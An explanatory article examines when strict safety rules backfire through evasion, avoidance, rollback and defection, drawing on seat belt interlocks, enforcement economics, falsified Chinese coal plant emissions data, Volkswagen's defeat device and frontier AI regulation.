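# When demanding safety requirements backfire by provoking evasion and defection

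## What does it mean for a safety requirement to backfire?

A safety requirement is a rule or commitment that obliges someone to reduce a danger, such as a limit on factory emissions or a device that every new car must have. A requirement backfires when it produces less safety in total than a milder one, or none, would have.

A possible example is a US seat belt rule. In August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to require an ignition interlock, which kept a new car from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. Some drivers disconnected it, and others complained to their representatives. About a year later, Congress forbade the agency to require interlocks or any warning buzzer lasting more than eight seconds.

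It is hard to say whether the interlock backfired, but it did raise belt use at first. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review requested by Congress, reports that roadside observers found 59 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars with the interlock, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with only a light and a buzzer. The gain then shrank as owners disconnected the system. The eight-second chime that replaced it had no measurable effect. In a test with rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with the chime buckled up, compared with 12.8 percent of those without it.

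But the milder rule already in place had achieved little either. Among 1972 cars, belt use was 25 percent with the buzzer and 23 percent without it. Any lasting harm from the interlock came through the ban that followed. Congress did not repeal the eight-second limit on buzzers until 2012. The ban, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2009), restricted only what NHTSA's standards could require or accept, so carmakers could still install longer reminders, but most did not do so for decades. Ford eventually introduced one, and the Transportation Research Board reported that early research found a 7 percent increase in belt use. Without the interlock, NHTSA might have required a reminder like Ford's much sooner, or it might have kept a buzzer that people ignored.

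The choice of comparison also matters in simpler cases. Suppose a rule requires a group of identical factories to cut their emissions by 90 percent, and three in ten obey while the rest do nothing. Total emissions fall by 27 percent. If eight in ten would have obeyed a rule requiring a 50 percent cut, emissions would have fallen by 40 percent under that rule. The stricter rule has backfired compared with the milder one, even though it is better than no rule.

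Some writers define backfiring more narrowly. Hillman (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire*, reserves the term for laws whose results are directly contrary to their aims, and Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, compare a regulated market with an unregulated one. A rule that doesn't backfire by either standard can still be a worse choice than a gentler rule.

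A safety requirement has not backfired just because some firms violate it. Coglianese's *Building Better Compliance* cites random inspections in which the US Environmental Protection Agency found violations at about 35 percent of facilities under a hazardous-waste rule and at slightly more than 60 percent under a water-pollution rule. It also cites a separate study in which Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton found that firms had cut some contaminated discharges by 80 to 90 percent in response to regulation rather than community pressure. The figures come from different firms, so they cannot be combined, but they are a reason not to treat a high violation rate as proof that a rule has failed.

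Saying that a requirement costs too much is different from saying that it backfires. Critics of the US Endangered Species Act, which restricts what landowners may do where protected animals live, argue that it holds back development. Supporters can answer that protecting the species is worth the lost development. Critics also argue that the Act drives owners to clear habitat before the restrictions apply, so that species disappear faster. Only the second argument claims that the Act backfires, and as Hillman points out, weighing costs and benefits cannot answer it. Answering it requires evidence about whether the Act has this effect.

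### Four responses that can cause backfire

Strict requirements lose safety through the reactions of the people and organisations they bind, or of the politicians who answer to them.

- Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding it. After China tightened its sulphur limits for coal power plants, some plants reported falls in pollution that satellites did not detect.
- Avoidance means escaping a rule legally, by changing a product, a firm's size or the place where an activity happens. A landowner who fells timber before a protected species can settle there has avoided the Endangered Species Act.
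- Rollback means that politicians or courts delay, weaken or repeal a requirement, as Congress did with the interlock.
- Defection means refusing, breaking or leaving an agreement or commitment that others expected to hold. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty under which it had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

Several of these can happen at once. Drivers who disconnected their interlocks were avoiding the standard, which applied to manufacturers, not motorists, and the complaints to Congress led to its rollback.

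None of the four is a backfire by itself. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet its standard for automatic emergency braking. That would be a rollback, but over ten or fifteen years a demanding standard that arrives two years late could still prevent more deaths than a lax one that arrives on time.

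### Stringency, enforcement and feasibility

People use "strict" for several properties of a rule that can vary separately. Stringency is how much the rule requires. Enforcement is how reliably the authorities catch and punish violators. Feasibility is whether those who must comply can do so with the technology, money and time they have.

The interlock was stringent, since an unbelted driver could not start the car. Enforcement was uneven, because carmakers installed the device but nothing in the standard stopped owners from disconnecting it. Feasibility was poor because the seat sensors were unreliable and many people found the belts clumsy. A less stringent rule might have survived, and so might the same rule five years later with better sensors, but we can't tell from this episode which change would have been enough.

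A more recent belt rule makes the three easier to tell apart. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems*, issued in January 2025, requires a front-seat warning that keeps sounding, once the car reaches 10 kilometres an hour, until the occupant buckles up. In 1974 Congress had refused to let the agency require even nine seconds of warning. But by the 2022 model year, about 93 percent of new vehicles already had a front-seat warning that sounded for at least a minute and a half, and buyers had accepted it.

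This time the carmakers' main objection was the deadline. Their trade association told NHTSA that manufacturers typically need 24 to 36 months to validate new software on a single model, and that the rule gave them 15 months to do so for every model. NHTSA's amending rule of the same title (2026) moved the deadlines for front seats (September 2026) and rear seats (September 2027) to September 2028, and left the warnings themselves almost unchanged. The change made the requirement more feasible without making it less strict. NHTSA relied largely on the industry's own account of its difficulties, and could not quantify the costs or benefits of the delay.

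Better enforcement does not solve every problem caused by strict requirements. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that provides a large language model and the firms that build products on it. Even with perfect enforcement, sufficiently strict regulation in this model may drive the provider out of the market.

A rule can also backfire because it is too weak or applies to the wrong party. Laufer and colleagues model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it to a particular use. Each can add safety at a cost that grows with the square of the amount it adds, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product. In a simple version, each firm earns 1 for every unit of total safety and pays the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so total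 safety is 1.0 and the developer's profit is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.8. The developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.8 regardless, and the developer's profit rises to 0.8. The rule lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.8, even though the market was already exceeding it. In the same example, a floor of 1.2 would raise safety to 1.2. Laufer and colleagues find that floors on both firms can do better than a floor on either alone. These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the effect in a real AI market, but they show that the milder of two requirements is not always the safer choice.

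### Requirements and demands

A requirement is in force, while a demand is something advocates or negotiators ask for before anyone has adopted it. In November 2007, two American groups, Public Citizen and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, petitioned NHTSA for a rule on rear-seat belt warnings. Their petition remained a demand until NHTSA issued the rule in January 2025, so for seventeen years carmakers had no rule to evade or lobby to repeal.

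While NHTSA was drafting the rule, the same groups argued that carmakers needed only one year to meet the rear-seat requirements. The agency first gave them more than two and a half years, then added another year. It never imposed the one-year deadline, so carmakers had no chance to miss it.

Demands can do harm, but in other ways. Officials may stop listening to a group they consider unrealistic, or an ambitious proposal may provoke opponents who would have ignored a modest one. A demand can also help, by making a less strict rule look moderate. Studies of firms under existing rules don't measure these effects. They help to predict what would happen if a demand were adopted in full. They are indirect evidence about whether to make the demand, because much of what advocates ask for is never enacted in its original form.

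### What evidence would show that stringency was to blame

Governments often write their strictest rules for the most dangerous industries, so a correlation between strict rules and bad outcomes is weak evidence that the rules caused the outcomes. To show that strictness made firms cheat or leave, a researcher has to compare similar firms under rules of different strictness. The researcher also has to measure the outcome with data the firms don't control, since a factory that falsifies its readings will look compliant in its own reports. The strict rule has to be judged against a milder one, because any rule will fall short of perfect compliance.

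The belt counts from the 1970s come fairly close to a like-for-like comparison. Observers on the street recorded who was wearing a belt, and the 1973 and 1974 cars were only one model year apart, although their owners may have differed too. The counts favour the stricter device for as long as it was in use. No similar comparison is possible for the backlash, because it happened once, in one legislature.

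Even a good measure of outcomes can mislead unless it is compared with what would have happened without the rule. Coglianese gives the example of American air, which became much cleaner over fifty years of regulation. Many polluting industries also moved abroad for cheaper labour in that time, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. By the same reasoning, a problem can worsen under a rule and still be smaller than it would have been without one.

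Failures picked out afterwards meet none of these conditions. A list of strict rules that collapsed leaves out those that lasted, and the people who compile such lists often oppose the rules. Hillman examines the fairness doctrine, under which the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues. The commission abandoned it in 1987, reasoning that broadcasters were avoiding controversy altogether to escape the obligation. It relied largely on assumptions about incentives and on testimony from broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the rule. After the decision, the president of NBC News could not think of a time when the doctrine had inhibited the network.

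On endangered species, Hillman found many anecdotes about landowners and one systematic comparison, by legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski. Rachlinski found that plants on private land faced greater risks in states that did not protect them than in states that did, the opposite of what a backfire would produce. However, he compared state laws on plants, while the anecdotes were mostly about federal rules on animals. Hillman concludes that lawmakers should start out suspicious of backfire claims. That seems right when the claim comes from an interested party, but Hillman hand-picked the examples, so they cannot show how rare real backfires are.

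### Frontier AI and the requirements on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available, or close to it. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, so few organisations build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and several companies in China. Many other firms adapt the models for particular uses, such as medical screening and word processing.

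These developers face requirements from laws, their own published policies and, so far only weakly, international agreements. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation as one way to decide which duties apply to which developers, as Laufer and colleagues note. California's SB 1047, which never became law, also took account of the money invested. A developer could stay just below such a threshold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists other moves to expect as duties grow heavier, including shifting functions across borders and passing risk to downstream users. The paper bases this on how regulated firms generally behave and has no data on how many AI developers have done these things.

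Some AI policy has already been rolled back. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the revocation of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, and its replacement by a deregulatory one. The revocation came after the presidency changed hands, so it is weak evidence that a milder order would have survived.

A company's own policy usually takes the form of a frontier safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, to the safeguards they require. The company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise that it would pause development regardless of what competitors did.

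International agreements on AI have mostly been declarations without penalties. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that no global authority exists to enforce a binding treaty, and that national laws would let developers exploit the differences between countries. For frontier AI, this argument still rests on incentives rather than observed defections, because no treaty yet sets binding limits on frontier models.

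## What happens in theory when a rule is tightened and enforcement is not?

Economists usually model obedience to a rule as a business decision. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money in another way. A firm under a safety rule similarly weighs the cost of complying against the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine. If inspectors catch one violator in ten and the fine is $50,000, the expected penalty is $5,000. A firm that cares only about its average profit will comply only if that costs less than $5,000.

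A stricter standard generally costs more to meet. If inspections and fines stay as they were, some firms that used to comply will find it cheaper to break the rule. The firms that still comply become safer, so total safety can rise or fall.

Fines cost the government much less than inspections, so in theory a regulator could raise the fine instead of inspecting more, but in practice it can rarely raise the fine far enough. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, gives the formula that follows from Becker's analysis, which sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. A violation that does $100,000 of harm and has a one in ten chance of detection would carry a fine of $1 million. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, points out that statutes often cap fines, that huge fines on an unlucky few look unfair, and that no firm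 can pay more than it owns. Some large companies lower that last limit on purpose by putting their riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets. Much of the theory is therefore about how strict the standard should be when penalties are limited.

### A fixed penalty for any violation

In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser modeled an agency with a fixed budget and a limit on the fines it could impose. The penalty was a lump sum, so a firm paid the same for a small violation as for a large one. They concluded that if some firms might not comply, the agency should usually set a milder standard than it would if every firm complied.

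Suppose a standard requires a level of safety s, and meeting it costs a firm t × s², where t is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across firms. The expected penalty for violating the standard is 1, however large the violation. A firm that violates will therefore do nothing for safety, because partial effort costs money without reducing the expected penalty.

At s = 1, even the firm with the highest costs pays only 1 to comply, which is no more than the penalty, so all the firms comply and average safety is 1. At s = 2, complying costs 4t, so only firms with t of 0.25 or less comply. That quarter of the firms provides safety of 2 and the rest provide none, so average safety falls by half, to 0.5.

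With a penalty of this kind, average safety is the standard multiplied by the share of firms that comply. Tightening backfires if compliance falls by a larger factor than the standard rises. Whether that happens depends on the firms' costs. If doubling the standard had only doubled the cost of meeting it, half the firms would have complied and average safety would have stayed at 1. If every firm's t had been 0.25 or less, all of them would have complied with the stricter standard and average safety would have doubled.

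So Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument allows for some increases in stringency to improve safety. In the example, raising s from 0.5 to 1 doubles safety. Tightening can backfire once the standard is strict enough that the firms with the highest compliance costs give up on complying, and firms know better than the regulator where that point is.

### Penalties that grow with the violation

Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, replied that the advice to set milder standards depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the violation. A court may fine a firm more for a large violation than for a small one. According to Cohen, Jones also argues that the expected penalty can rise with the size of the violation even if the fine does not, because serious violations are easier to detect and the agency can send its inspectors where it expects to find them. This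 applies even when the agency's budget is fixed.

Suppose the firms in the example face an expected penalty equal to their shortfall. A firm that provides safety of x now pays t × x² for it, plus an expected penalty of s − x. For each unit of safety, a small improvement saves the firm 1 in penalties and costs it 2tx. These are equal at x = 1/(2t), so the firm improves until it reaches that level or the standard, s, whichever is lower.

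At s = 1, half of the firms comply and the others provide between 0.5 and 1, so average safety across all firms is about 0.85. At s = 2, only a quarter comply, but average safety rises to about 1.19. A firm with t = 0.4, for instance, raises its safety from 1 to 1.25 but no longer complies.

Real penalties often combine a fixed part with a part that grows with the seriousness of the violation. *To Comply or Not To Comply* (Arguedas, 2008) cites US water-pollution penalties in which the part unrelated to seriousness ranged from about 3 percent to almost 84 percent of the total. The table applies four penalties to the same invented industry.

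| Expected penalty for violating | Average safety at s = 1 | Average safety at s = 2 | Firms complying at s = 1 | Firms complying at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the shortfall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.5 plus half the shortfall | 0.95 | 0.93 | 93% | 33% |
| The shortfall | 0.85 | 1.19 | 50% | 25% |
| The shortfall squared | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |

With the half-and-half penalty, tightening the standard makes almost no difference. When the penalty is the square of the shortfall, almost no firm complies fully, yet doubling the standard doubles average safety. The stricter standard puts every firm further below it, where each additional unit of shortfall adds more to the penalty, so every firm does more to improve safety.

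Arguedas derives the general version of this result. If the penalty rises at an increasing rate with the size of the violation, a stricter standard makes violators pollute less. If it rises at a constant rate, violators do not respond to the standard at all. In the third row of the table, all of the gain comes from firms that were meeting the old standard and could cut pollution further.

Jones also reviewed how American agencies inspected and penalised firms, and found a wide variety of penalty structures. The policies in then-recent environmental statutes suggested that an agency short of resources should make its standards stricter, the opposite of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice. Neilson and Kim reach a similar result in a model where the agency chooses both the standard and how to enforce it. If its budget is small enough, it sets the strictest standard possible. This predicts what such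 an agency would do, which may not be what is best for the public.

Milder standards can still make sense when penalties grow with the violation. Arguedas shows that a regulator able to redesign both the penalty and the standard can replace any policy that firms violate with one that they obey, at the same level of pollution and lower cost. The saving comes mainly from not having to impose fines. This favours a moderate standard with a reliable penalty over a severe one that most firms violate. But many agencies can't redesign penalties, because legislatures and courts decide much of the penalty for a violation. For an agency that can change only the standard, Jones's disagreement with Viscusi and Zeckhauser still applies.

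### What the example leaves out

The example has assumed that firms cannot leave. When the penalty equals the shortfall, the firm with the highest costs provides safety of 0.5 whether the standard s is 1 or 2, but its total bill for safety and penalties rises from 0.75 to 1.75. Suppose that firms can move somewhere without the rule, and will do so if their bill exceeds 1.5. At s = 1 they all stay. At s = 2 half of them leave, and if they provide no safety in their new location, average safety across the original industry falls back to 0.85, which erases the entire gain from tightening. If firms left at a slightly lower bill, the stricter rule would backfire. But if the departing firms closed down instead of moving, and nobody replaced them, the danger they posed would disappear.

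Inspectors' mistakes can also drive firms away from better technology. *Discouragement through incentives* (Vinogradov and Shadrina, 2018) models a company choosing between an old technology that already has its permits and a better one that must be shown to comply with the rule. For illustration, suppose the old technology earns 7, while the new one earns 10 if the company ignores the rule and 8 if it complies. Inspectors wrongly fail one compliant company in five. An expected fine of 2.5 is just enough to deter violation. A compliant company loses an average of 0.5 to mistaken fines, leaving it with 7.5, so it still prefers the new technology.

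If a stricter rule reduces the earnings from compliance to 7.5 and the expected fine stays at 2.5, the company will adopt the new technology and break the rule, because that earns 7.5 and complying earns only 7. To deter this, the regulator must raise the expected fine to just over 3.1. Mistaken fines then cost a compliant company more than 0.6, so complying earns less than 6.9 and the company keeps the old technology. If the old technology is the more dangerous one, the public is less safe even though nobody has broken the rule.

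Another simplification is that the expected penalty stays at 1 no matter how many firms violate. Real agencies have to pay for each case. *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice* (Garvie and Keeler, 1994) models a regulator that divides a limited budget between monitoring firms and pursuing the violators it finds. The size of the fine depends partly on how much the regulator spends on the case. When the same budget has to cover more firms, the regulator monitors a smaller proportion of them and violations grow.

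A stricter standard could strain a budget in a similar way by creating more violators. In the fixed-penalty example, the agency might be able to keep the expected penalty at 1 only while no more than half of the industry is in violation. Beyond that, the same total in fines would be spread over more firms. At s = 1 this limit makes no difference, because every firm complies. At s = 2, three quarters of the firms would violate even with the full penalty, so the expected penalty falls, which leads more firms to violate and lowers it further. Eventually only about 15 percent of firms comply and average safety is 0.29, compared with 0.5 when the expected penalty stays at 1. Tightening the standard can therefore reduce safety more when the agency's budget is held constant than when the expected penalty is.

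The example also assumes that violators do nothing, but in reality they may do something worse than the old rule allowed. Cohen cites an estimate by Sigman that banning the legal disposal of used oil, and requiring its reuse or recycling instead, would significantly increase illegal dumping. Dumping is more hazardous than the legal disposal the ban would end. In such cases, a tighter rule can backfire even when most firms obey it, if the others do enough additional damage.

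### When larger penalties misfire

Legislators who want people to obey a strict standard may try to raise the fines. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if punishments are very high. Building on this idea, *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) models courts that convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. In this model, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty increases. If courts convict half of all violators when the fine is 10, but only one in ten when it is 40, quadrupling the fine cuts the expected penalty from 5 to 4.

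Andreoni concludes that imposing the maximum fine for every infraction may encourage violations, and that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. Jones finds that stricter standards can work under this kind of penalty. Neither result rules out large fines for large violations.

Firms can also spend money on resisting the penalty. Kambhu (1989), in *Regulatory standards, noncompliance and enforcement*, models a firm that can reduce its fine either by improving its performance or by paying lawyers to argue the fine down. Heyes explains that a stricter standard increases the fine a violator faces, which makes lawyers a better investment. Once the lawyers have reduced the share of the fine that the firm pays, each improvement in performance saves it less money, so it makes fewer improvements. In Kambhu's model, tightening the standard always makes violators perform worse.

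In the example, suppose the penalty equals the shortfall and a firm can halve its penalty by spending 0.5 on lawyers. For the firm with the highest costs, the lawyers are not worth hiring at s = 1, so it provides safety of 0.5. At s = 2 its penalty would be three times as large, so it hires them and cuts its safety to 0.25. Average safety across the industry is then 0.95, which is below the 1.19 it would have been without lawyers but still above the 0.85 under the milder standard. Kambhu's result is about firms in violation, and an industry also contains firms that comply.

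The result also depends on the penalty rising linearly with the size of the violation. As Heyes points out, such a penalty gives violators no direct reason to respond to a tighter standard, so only the effect of the lawyers remains. If the penalty rose at an increasing rate, tightening the standard would push violators to improve, and that could outweigh the legal resistance. Even then, tightening would achieve less than a model without lawyers predicts.

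Besides hiring lawyers, firms can resist enforcement by making themselves harder to inspect. Heyes gives the example of firms buying the land around a plant, since American inspectors have to begin their work from outside the fence. More frequent inspections can encourage such spending, whereas more thorough ones can make it less worthwhile. Heyes also discusses a model by Nowell and Shogren in which firms choose between dumping waste legally and illegally and can contest any fine. In this model, making legal dumping cheaper always reduces illegal dumping, but raising the fine might increase it.

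### Harrington's puzzle

If firms complied only when the expected penalty exceeded the cost of complying, hardly any would comply with many real rules. In 1988 the economist Harrington pointed out how weak pollution penalties were. Heyes reports that Connecticut authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221, which is less than $6 for each recorded violation. Yet most American firms appeared to comply most of the time. In the pulp and paper industry, for instance, Cohen reports an average compliance rate of 75 percent between 1982 and 1985.

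Some of this compliance may not have been real, because agencies usually count a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. Cohen cites a 1979 government audit in which only 200 of 921 pollution sources thought to be complying actually were. Heyes, citing an audit from the same year, gives a figure of just 3 percent. But many violations seem to have been brief. An early White House study estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources violated their air-pollution limits, but only 11 percent of the time.

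Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat firms according to their records. Suppose complying costs a firm 12 a year and the largest possible fine is 10. If the agency fined every violation, the firm would pay 10 each year and never comply. Instead, the agency excuses a violation if the firm passed its last inspection and imposes the full fine if it failed. A firm that has just failed can comply for a year, regain its good standing, and then violate for a year without being fined. With annual inspections, alternating this way costs 12 every two years, compared with 20 for violating throughout. The firm complies half the time and the agency never collects a fine.

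Heyes and Rickman found that agencies can get a similar result by linking different rules. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each costing 15 to follow and each carrying a fine of 10. It will break both and pay 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept, because it then pays only 15. In both models the leniency produces the compliance, so a campaigner who sued over every ignored violation could reduce compliance.

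These arrangements let a regulator enforce stricter standards than its fines alone would support, but only up to a point. If a tighter standard raised the cost in Harrington's example from 12 to 21, regaining good standing would no longer be worthwhile, and the firm would stop complying altogether.

Firms may also comply for reasons that have little to do with fines. Cohen lists concern for reputation, managers who think compliance is right, and mistakes about the risk. In one survey, small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated their chance of inspection. If such motives are strong, fewer firms will abandon a stricter rule than a comparison of costs and fines predicts. But the motives may depend on the rule. Cohen notes that sociologists expect more compliance when people see a rule as legitimate and fairly applied, and Heyes cites Frey's argument that coercion can weaken people's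 willingness to do something voluntarily. It takes field studies to measure how much harsh enforcement does this in practice.

### When theory predicts backfire

The models predict that a stricter standard will reduce safety in the following circumstances:

- The expected penalty is much the same for small and large violations, and so many firms are near the point of giving up that compliance falls by a larger factor than the standard rises.
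- The standard creates more violators than the agency can afford to pursue, so the expected penalty falls just as the cost of complying goes up.
- The rule raises the total bill for firms that can move their activity out of its reach, and they are less safe there than they would have been under a milder rule.
- The money at stake makes it worthwhile for many firms to fight or hide from enforcement, and the penalty does not rise steeply enough to offset this.
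- Firms that break the stricter rule do something more dangerous than the milder rule allowed, and the additional harm exceeds what the other firms prevent.

Any one of these can be enough if it is severe, and two mild ones can be enough together. For example, a firm that could afford the higher penalties may leave once it also has to pay for lawyers. But a regulator with unused capacity to detect and punish violations can tighten a standard considerably before any of these applies. Treaties and competition between AI developers need different models, because countries and companies can often refuse to be bound in the first place.

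## When do firms falsify their results instead of complying?

A firm that finds a limit too expensive to meet can violate it openly and take the penalty, or it can falsely report that it complied. The closest test of whether strict limits encourage false reports comes from Chinese coal power plants. In July 2014, China lowered its limit on sulphur dioxide, a gas linked to respiratory illness, for existing plants. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas to 200 in most regions and to 50 in 47 heavily polluted and populous cities, which the government called key regions. Plants in the same industry therefore faced two different new limits from the same day.

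Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' own readings with satellite data that the plants could not alter. The plants' readings came from chimney monitors, which sent them to public websites every hour. The satellite data came from a NASA instrument that measured sulphur dioxide in the air above each area. Because the instrument could not distinguish individual chimneys, the researchers averaged its readings within 35 kilometres of each plant. They used only the 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the power-plant capacity within that radius. They then estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline, adjusting for the season and, in the satellite data, for the weather.

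| Where | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

The study gives these changes in log points, which overstate large falls. In ordinary percentages, plants reported falls of 28 percent in most regions and 40 percent in key regions, while the satellite readings fell by 19 percent in most regions.

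Where the limit was 200, the satellites confirmed that pollution had fallen. They measured a smaller fall than the plants reported, but the circles also contained other sources of pollution. Among plants with at least 70 percent of the capacity in their circle, the two falls were almost equal, at about 27 percent. In the key regions, the plants reported an even larger fall, but the satellites detected none.

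Gaps in the data were another hint of manipulation. Some plants stopped supplying readings, for 19 days on average, and said their pollution controls were not working properly. When the readings resumed, reported compliance was much better in key regions but had barely changed in other regions.

However, many plants in key regions reported readings over the limit. The share of hourly readings that met the standard fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent after the deadline, and nearly half of the plants there had still not complied by June 2016. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was "far from universal".

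### How much the Chinese study can show

The result for key regions is based on only 190 monthly observations over 33 months, or about six to eight plants' worth. The satellite data are also noisy. The margin of error for key regions runs from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 22 percent, so pollution there could have fallen almost as much as it did under the milder limit.

A fall as large as the plants' own readings show is less likely. If the satellites had detected the same share of the reported fall as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 28 percent. But the plants' readings also have a wide margin of error, so the mismatch is only suggestive.

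Nobody in this study saw a plant falsify its results. Karplus and colleagues point out that plants might have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. The chimney monitors also measured the gas's concentration, not its total amount, so a plant that burned more coal could have honestly reported cleaner exhaust while emitting as much gas as before. The researchers checked whether increased pollution from nearby factories had masked a real improvement at the plants, and found no sign that it had.

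Even if the plants did falsify their readings, the stricter limit may not have backfired. Plants in key regions reported an average of 89 milligrams before the deadline, so most would already have met a limit of 200. The satellites might have detected no improvement under that limit either. In the other regions, the average was 170 and plants varied much more, so many had to cut their emissions. The study gives stronger evidence that strict limits can lead to false reports than that a milder limit would have produced cleaner air.

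The method compares each plant with itself within a calendar year, so the estimates come mainly from the difference between the two halves of 2014. A plant that needed new equipment to get down to 50 milligrams may not have been able to install it by December.

Commentators drew different lessons. Jackson Ewing of Duke University told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio programme, that heavy regulation can work against a government's own environmental goals. On the same programme, the legal scholar Eric Orts hypothesised that some plants "just gave up" on the limit and looked for ways to stay out of trouble. Karplus argued in MIT's *Checking China's pollution by satellite* that tighter standards are necessary but not sufficient. The paper itself suggests giving plants more time while signalling strong enforcement, putting monitors on every boiler, and raising the penalties for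 false data, but it does not recommend a milder limit.

### Why lie instead of admitting a violation?

The penalty for lying matters because a firm may falsify its results when that costs less than complying or admitting a violation. Suppose a firm can meet an old limit at a cost of 3 and a stricter one at a cost of 8, and the penalty for an admitted violation is 6. Falsifying the readings costs 1 to arrange, and the regulator catches one falsifier in five and fines it 15, so falsifying costs 4 on average. The firm would comply with the old limit but falsify its readings under the stricter one.

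Doubling the penalty for admitted violations would change nothing, because the firm isn't admitting any. Doubling the fine for falsification would raise the average cost of lying to 7, so the firm would admit its violation and pay 6. The air would be no cleaner, but the regulator would know where the problem was. To make the firm comply, the regulator has to make lying and admitting each cost more than 8.

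Karplus and colleagues report that China's penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, and that early regulations did not explain how officials should identify falsification.

Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes firms in Hebei province that were caught falsifying their readings. Executives of a heating company were in police detention for altering its monitoring system so that the readings stayed within the legal range. A glass manufacturer had hired an unlicensed equipment maker to help it alter its nitrogen oxide readings. These cases show that falsification happened, but not how common it was or whether milder limits would have prevented it.

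Many Chinese plants could probably have polluted less than they did. Karplus and Wu (2021), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, found that sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal plants fell by 25 to 27 percent during central government inspections, then rose again. If those readings were accurate, the plants could cut emissions, but their operators did not think it worth the money once the inspectors had left.

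Firms also exploit gaps in monitoring when regulators have not tightened a limit. *Pollution in the Rain*, by Zhao and Yuan, cites a 2021 study by Zou finding that American firms emit more on unmonitored days. Zhao and Yuan's own research suggests that Chinese factories time their water pollution to coincide with rain, so even continuous monitoring leaves gaps. Stricter rules make cheating more attractive, but some firms will cheat on a moderate rule if cheating is easy.

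### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the mid-2000s the United States phased in a much lower limit on nitrogen oxides from cars. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen had to certify its new diesel cars at about 0.07 grams per mile. From 2009, the European limit for diesels was about four times as high.

Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines, but the heat and excess air that make them efficient also produce nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had several ways of removing the gases, and each had a cost:

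- Recirculating more exhaust through the engine lowers the temperature, but it creates soot that clogs the particle filter.
- A trap in the exhaust can store the gases, but the engine must regularly burn extra fuel to clean it.
- Injecting a urea solution into the exhaust breaks the gases down, but the car needs another tank, which someone has to refill.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. According to the statement of facts it accepted, supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limit and attract enough American buyers. The authorities would not certify a car that openly failed the limit, so admitting even a small violation would have meant losing the whole market.

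Engineers instead wrote software, known as a defeat device, to recognise the official laboratory test. The test follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves because the car is on rollers. The software checked the car's speed, steering, running time and air pressure against that pattern. If they matched, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

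An episode in the statement of facts shows how costly real compliance would have been. Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in the clean-running test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the parts. They made the software better at recognising the test, so that the cars would spend less time in that mode.

The official test could not have revealed this. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 generally met it. California's air regulator then began its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software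 update, but they still polluted far too much. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The strict American limit gave Volkswagen a motive to cheat, but a milder one probably wouldn't have kept the company honest. Volkswagen sold most of the affected cars in Europe, where the limit was looser. Other makers' diesels also exceeded the European limit on the road. In 2014 the ICCT reported that diesel cars certified to Europe's newest standard emitted about seven times its limit on average. The BMW's results suggest that the American limit was achievable, at least in a large and expensive car.

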